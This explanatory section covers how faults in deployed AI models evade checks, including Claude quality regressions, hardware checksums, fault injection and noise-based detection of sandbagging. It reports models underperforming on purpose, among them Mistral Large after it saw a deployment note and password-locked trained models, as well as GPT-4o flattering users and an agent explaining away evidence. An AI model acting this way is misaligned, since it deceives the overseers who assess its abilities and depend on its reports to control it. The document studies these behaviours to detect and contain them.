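Anthropic's investigations of declining quality in Claude show how faults get past a developer's routine checks. In 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups before wider release. The evaluations missed bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The bugs affected different platforms at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

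An average over all traffic can hide a fault that affects only some servers. The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If a similar bug doubled the harmful-response rate on those requests from 0.1% to 0.2%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.1008%. Detecting that rise would take about 246 million responses from before the change and the same number from after it. Testing the affected servers separately would take 23,500 from each period. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

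Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

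The instruction to write shorter replies had also passed weeks of internal testing. Investigators found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic learned of these problems through users' complaints. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the analysis found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms described in the two match closely. A similar audit could look for changes in values, such as an agent asking for permission less often.

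Users are unlikely to help developers notice when a model starts refusing fewer harmful requests, and developers tend to find only what they test for. When OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, it had no pre-release evaluation that tracked flattery. The update got good results on the other tests, but those tests could not reveal the problem.

### Catching corrupted calculations

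Hardware faults are easier to check for in one respect, because a calculation has a right answer and engineers can detect an error without defining good behaviour.

In 2025, Meta described three tools that search its data centres for faulty chips. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers all of them every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers all the machines within days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests. Meta says this tool outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

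Some faults appear only during particular calculations, so Lei and colleagues built a system that checks training as it happens. One of its methods uses a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of training. If A and B are grids of numbers and **1** is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies by A. For example,

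$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by a column of these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU had written 58 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 101, and the mismatch with 93 would expose the error. The check takes little computation because it multiplies A by one column instead of a whole grid.

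Rounding complicates this check because the two sides rarely match exactly in 16-bit arithmetic. Lei and colleagues therefore compute the sums from the more precise 32-bit numbers that GPUs use internally. In tests with injected errors, these sums detected nearly every error as large as a typical rounding difference. With sums based on 16-bit results, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected.

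The system also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The system keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the fingerprint of the second, which should be identical. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. When a checksum looks suspicious, the system repeats the calculation during an idle moment before reporting a fault. Operators can then remove the GPU and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

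The system slowed training by only 0.86%, because it applied the checksums to a sample of operations. Checking every matrix multiplication added about 2.4% overhead on average. The researchers also tested eight machines known to be faulty. The system flagged all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two. One of the eight had a flipped bit in memory that error-correcting circuits should have caught but did not. During the deployment, other methods found only one faulty GPU that the system had missed, and its error was in a part of the model that the system did not cover. Some silent errors may still have gone unnoticed.

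Passing a test once does not prove that a machine is free of faults. One GPU passed every offline test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later.

The system also caught a software bug that made the training program write to the wrong part of memory. But it would not have caught the reversed reward in GPT-2's training, because the hardware had correctly calculated what the code specified.

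Meta describes a check for finished models that records the normal range of each neuron's output and flags departures from it. The check takes a lot of computation, so Meta suggests applying it to a sample of requests. The company also warns that corrupted outputs can bypass policies on privacy and integrity. Its account is one of the few in engineering to connect hardware faults with what a system permits.

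### Breaking a system on purpose

Engineers often test a safeguard by causing the fault it should withstand, a method called fault injection. Rubey and colleagues did this when they flipped bits in agents' weights. Before releasing a model, a developer could inject the faults it expects, for example by compressing the model, dropping the most probable token, deleting part of the system prompt or giving the model false information about its surroundings. After each fault, testers would measure the model's ability, its harmful responses and its refusals of harmless requests.

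By the 3/n rule, if 300 random faults cause no selective loss, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such faults do. Testing each fault with 50 requests, enough to reveal a large loss, would take 15,000 responses. This test would not find a rare worst-case fault, and training that widens a model's basin would not necessarily protect against one.

Noise can also help to reveal behaviour that a model is hiding. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, could make its developers underestimate what it can do. Tice and colleagues reasoned that random noise should hardly ever improve a model that is doing its best, but might disrupt sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. They added noise to the weights at 100 levels, repeated this with five random draws, and calculated the improvement ratio

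$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}.$$

Picking the best of several hundred noisy copies raises φ a little by luck. φ averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 in models performing normally, depending on the model and test, and ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 in sandbagging models. A simple classifier based on φ separated the two groups about 96% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

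Most of these models were sandbagging because the researchers had told or trained them to. In a more realistic case, the researchers told Mistral Large to do its best, but also showed it a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 20 of 30 problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning did not mention the note.

The method worked less well in a harder test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. When the researchers later tried adding noise, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04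 on tasks where it was not, a gap too small to be a reliable signal. Scores sometimes rose even when the prompt included the password. Trying many noise levels also takes a lot of computation on long tasks.

Taylor and colleagues found much larger ratios, about two, in models that they had only instructed to underperform. But training alone does not explain the weak result, because Tice and colleagues had found ratios of three and five in two smaller models trained with passwords. Taylor and colleagues trained one of their models to closely imitate a weaker model's predictions, which may have made its sandbagging harder to disrupt.

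Training a model on a single correct example from a task restored its full performance on that task. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not help.

Noise helps detect a hidden behaviour only if it disrupts that behaviour more easily than the model's other abilities. A broad change in values, like the general misbehaviour in Turner and colleagues' experiment, might withstand the noise, in which case the test would wrongly indicate that nothing had changed.

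### Limiting the damage

Different containment measures work against different faults:

| Measure | Faults it covers | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums on weights | Corrupted or substituted weights | Bad values from training, errors in calculation |
| Checksums on prompts | Altered or outdated instructions | Approved instructions that are wrong |
| Staged release | Bugs in new models, prompts or code | Faults that appear later or only on rare requests |
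| Rollback | Harmful recent changes | Faults the earlier version shares |
| Automatic stop | Faults that a check detects in time | Undetected faults, situations where stopping does harm |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and with a good method any accidental change will almost certainly alter it. Operators need to recalculate it from the copy in use, because memory faults can corrupt weights after a server has loaded them. A compressed copy has a different checksum from the original, so a server that accepts only approved checksums would reject a compressed copy that nobody had tested. A similar check on prompts could have caught Grok's obsolete instructions if xAI had removed them from the approved list. It would not have caught the false statement in Anthropic's hacking tests, because the prompt was exactly what its authors had written.

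In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Anthropic now plans to add waiting periods, which it calls soak periods, for changes that might make Claude less capable. Rare faults take longer to appear when few people use the new version. If a service handles a million messages a day and sends 1% to the new version, collecting 23,500 responses takes more than two days. Few of those messages will be harmful requests, so testers have to send some themselves.

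Rollback returns a system to an earlier version. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly and began restoring the previous model on Monday, according to its account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). In 2025, Anthropic rolled back a suspect change on Claude Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the bug there. This is sensible when a fault may have affected values, because waiting for proof would leave the suspect version in use.

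Rolling back to an earlier version may not remove the fault, because that version may have it too. The error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward code went unnoticed across several models, according to Redwood Research, so going back one model might not have helped. If the corruption happened during training, engineers have to return to a copy saved before it began, and the later they detect it, the more work they lose. Rollback also cannot undo what an agent has already done to other people's systems.

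A check can reveal a fault without identifying its cause. If a server's weights fail their checksum, the operator can still take it out of service while other servers handle its traffic. Stopping an agent also requires revoking its passwords and network access from outside, because a model that explains away evidence, as Mythos 5 did, may also explain away a warning. Software can also check conditions before a run starts. Before a test that is meant to be isolated from outside networks, it could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it connects. This check would probably have prevented Anthropic's four hacking incidents.

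The amount of doubt that should trigger a stop depends on the stakes, as it does when an agent is unsure whether its target is real. More than one mechanism should be able to trigger the stop. Engineers also have to decide in advance where an agent can safely stop, because a half-finished database update may do more harm than a complete one or none at all.
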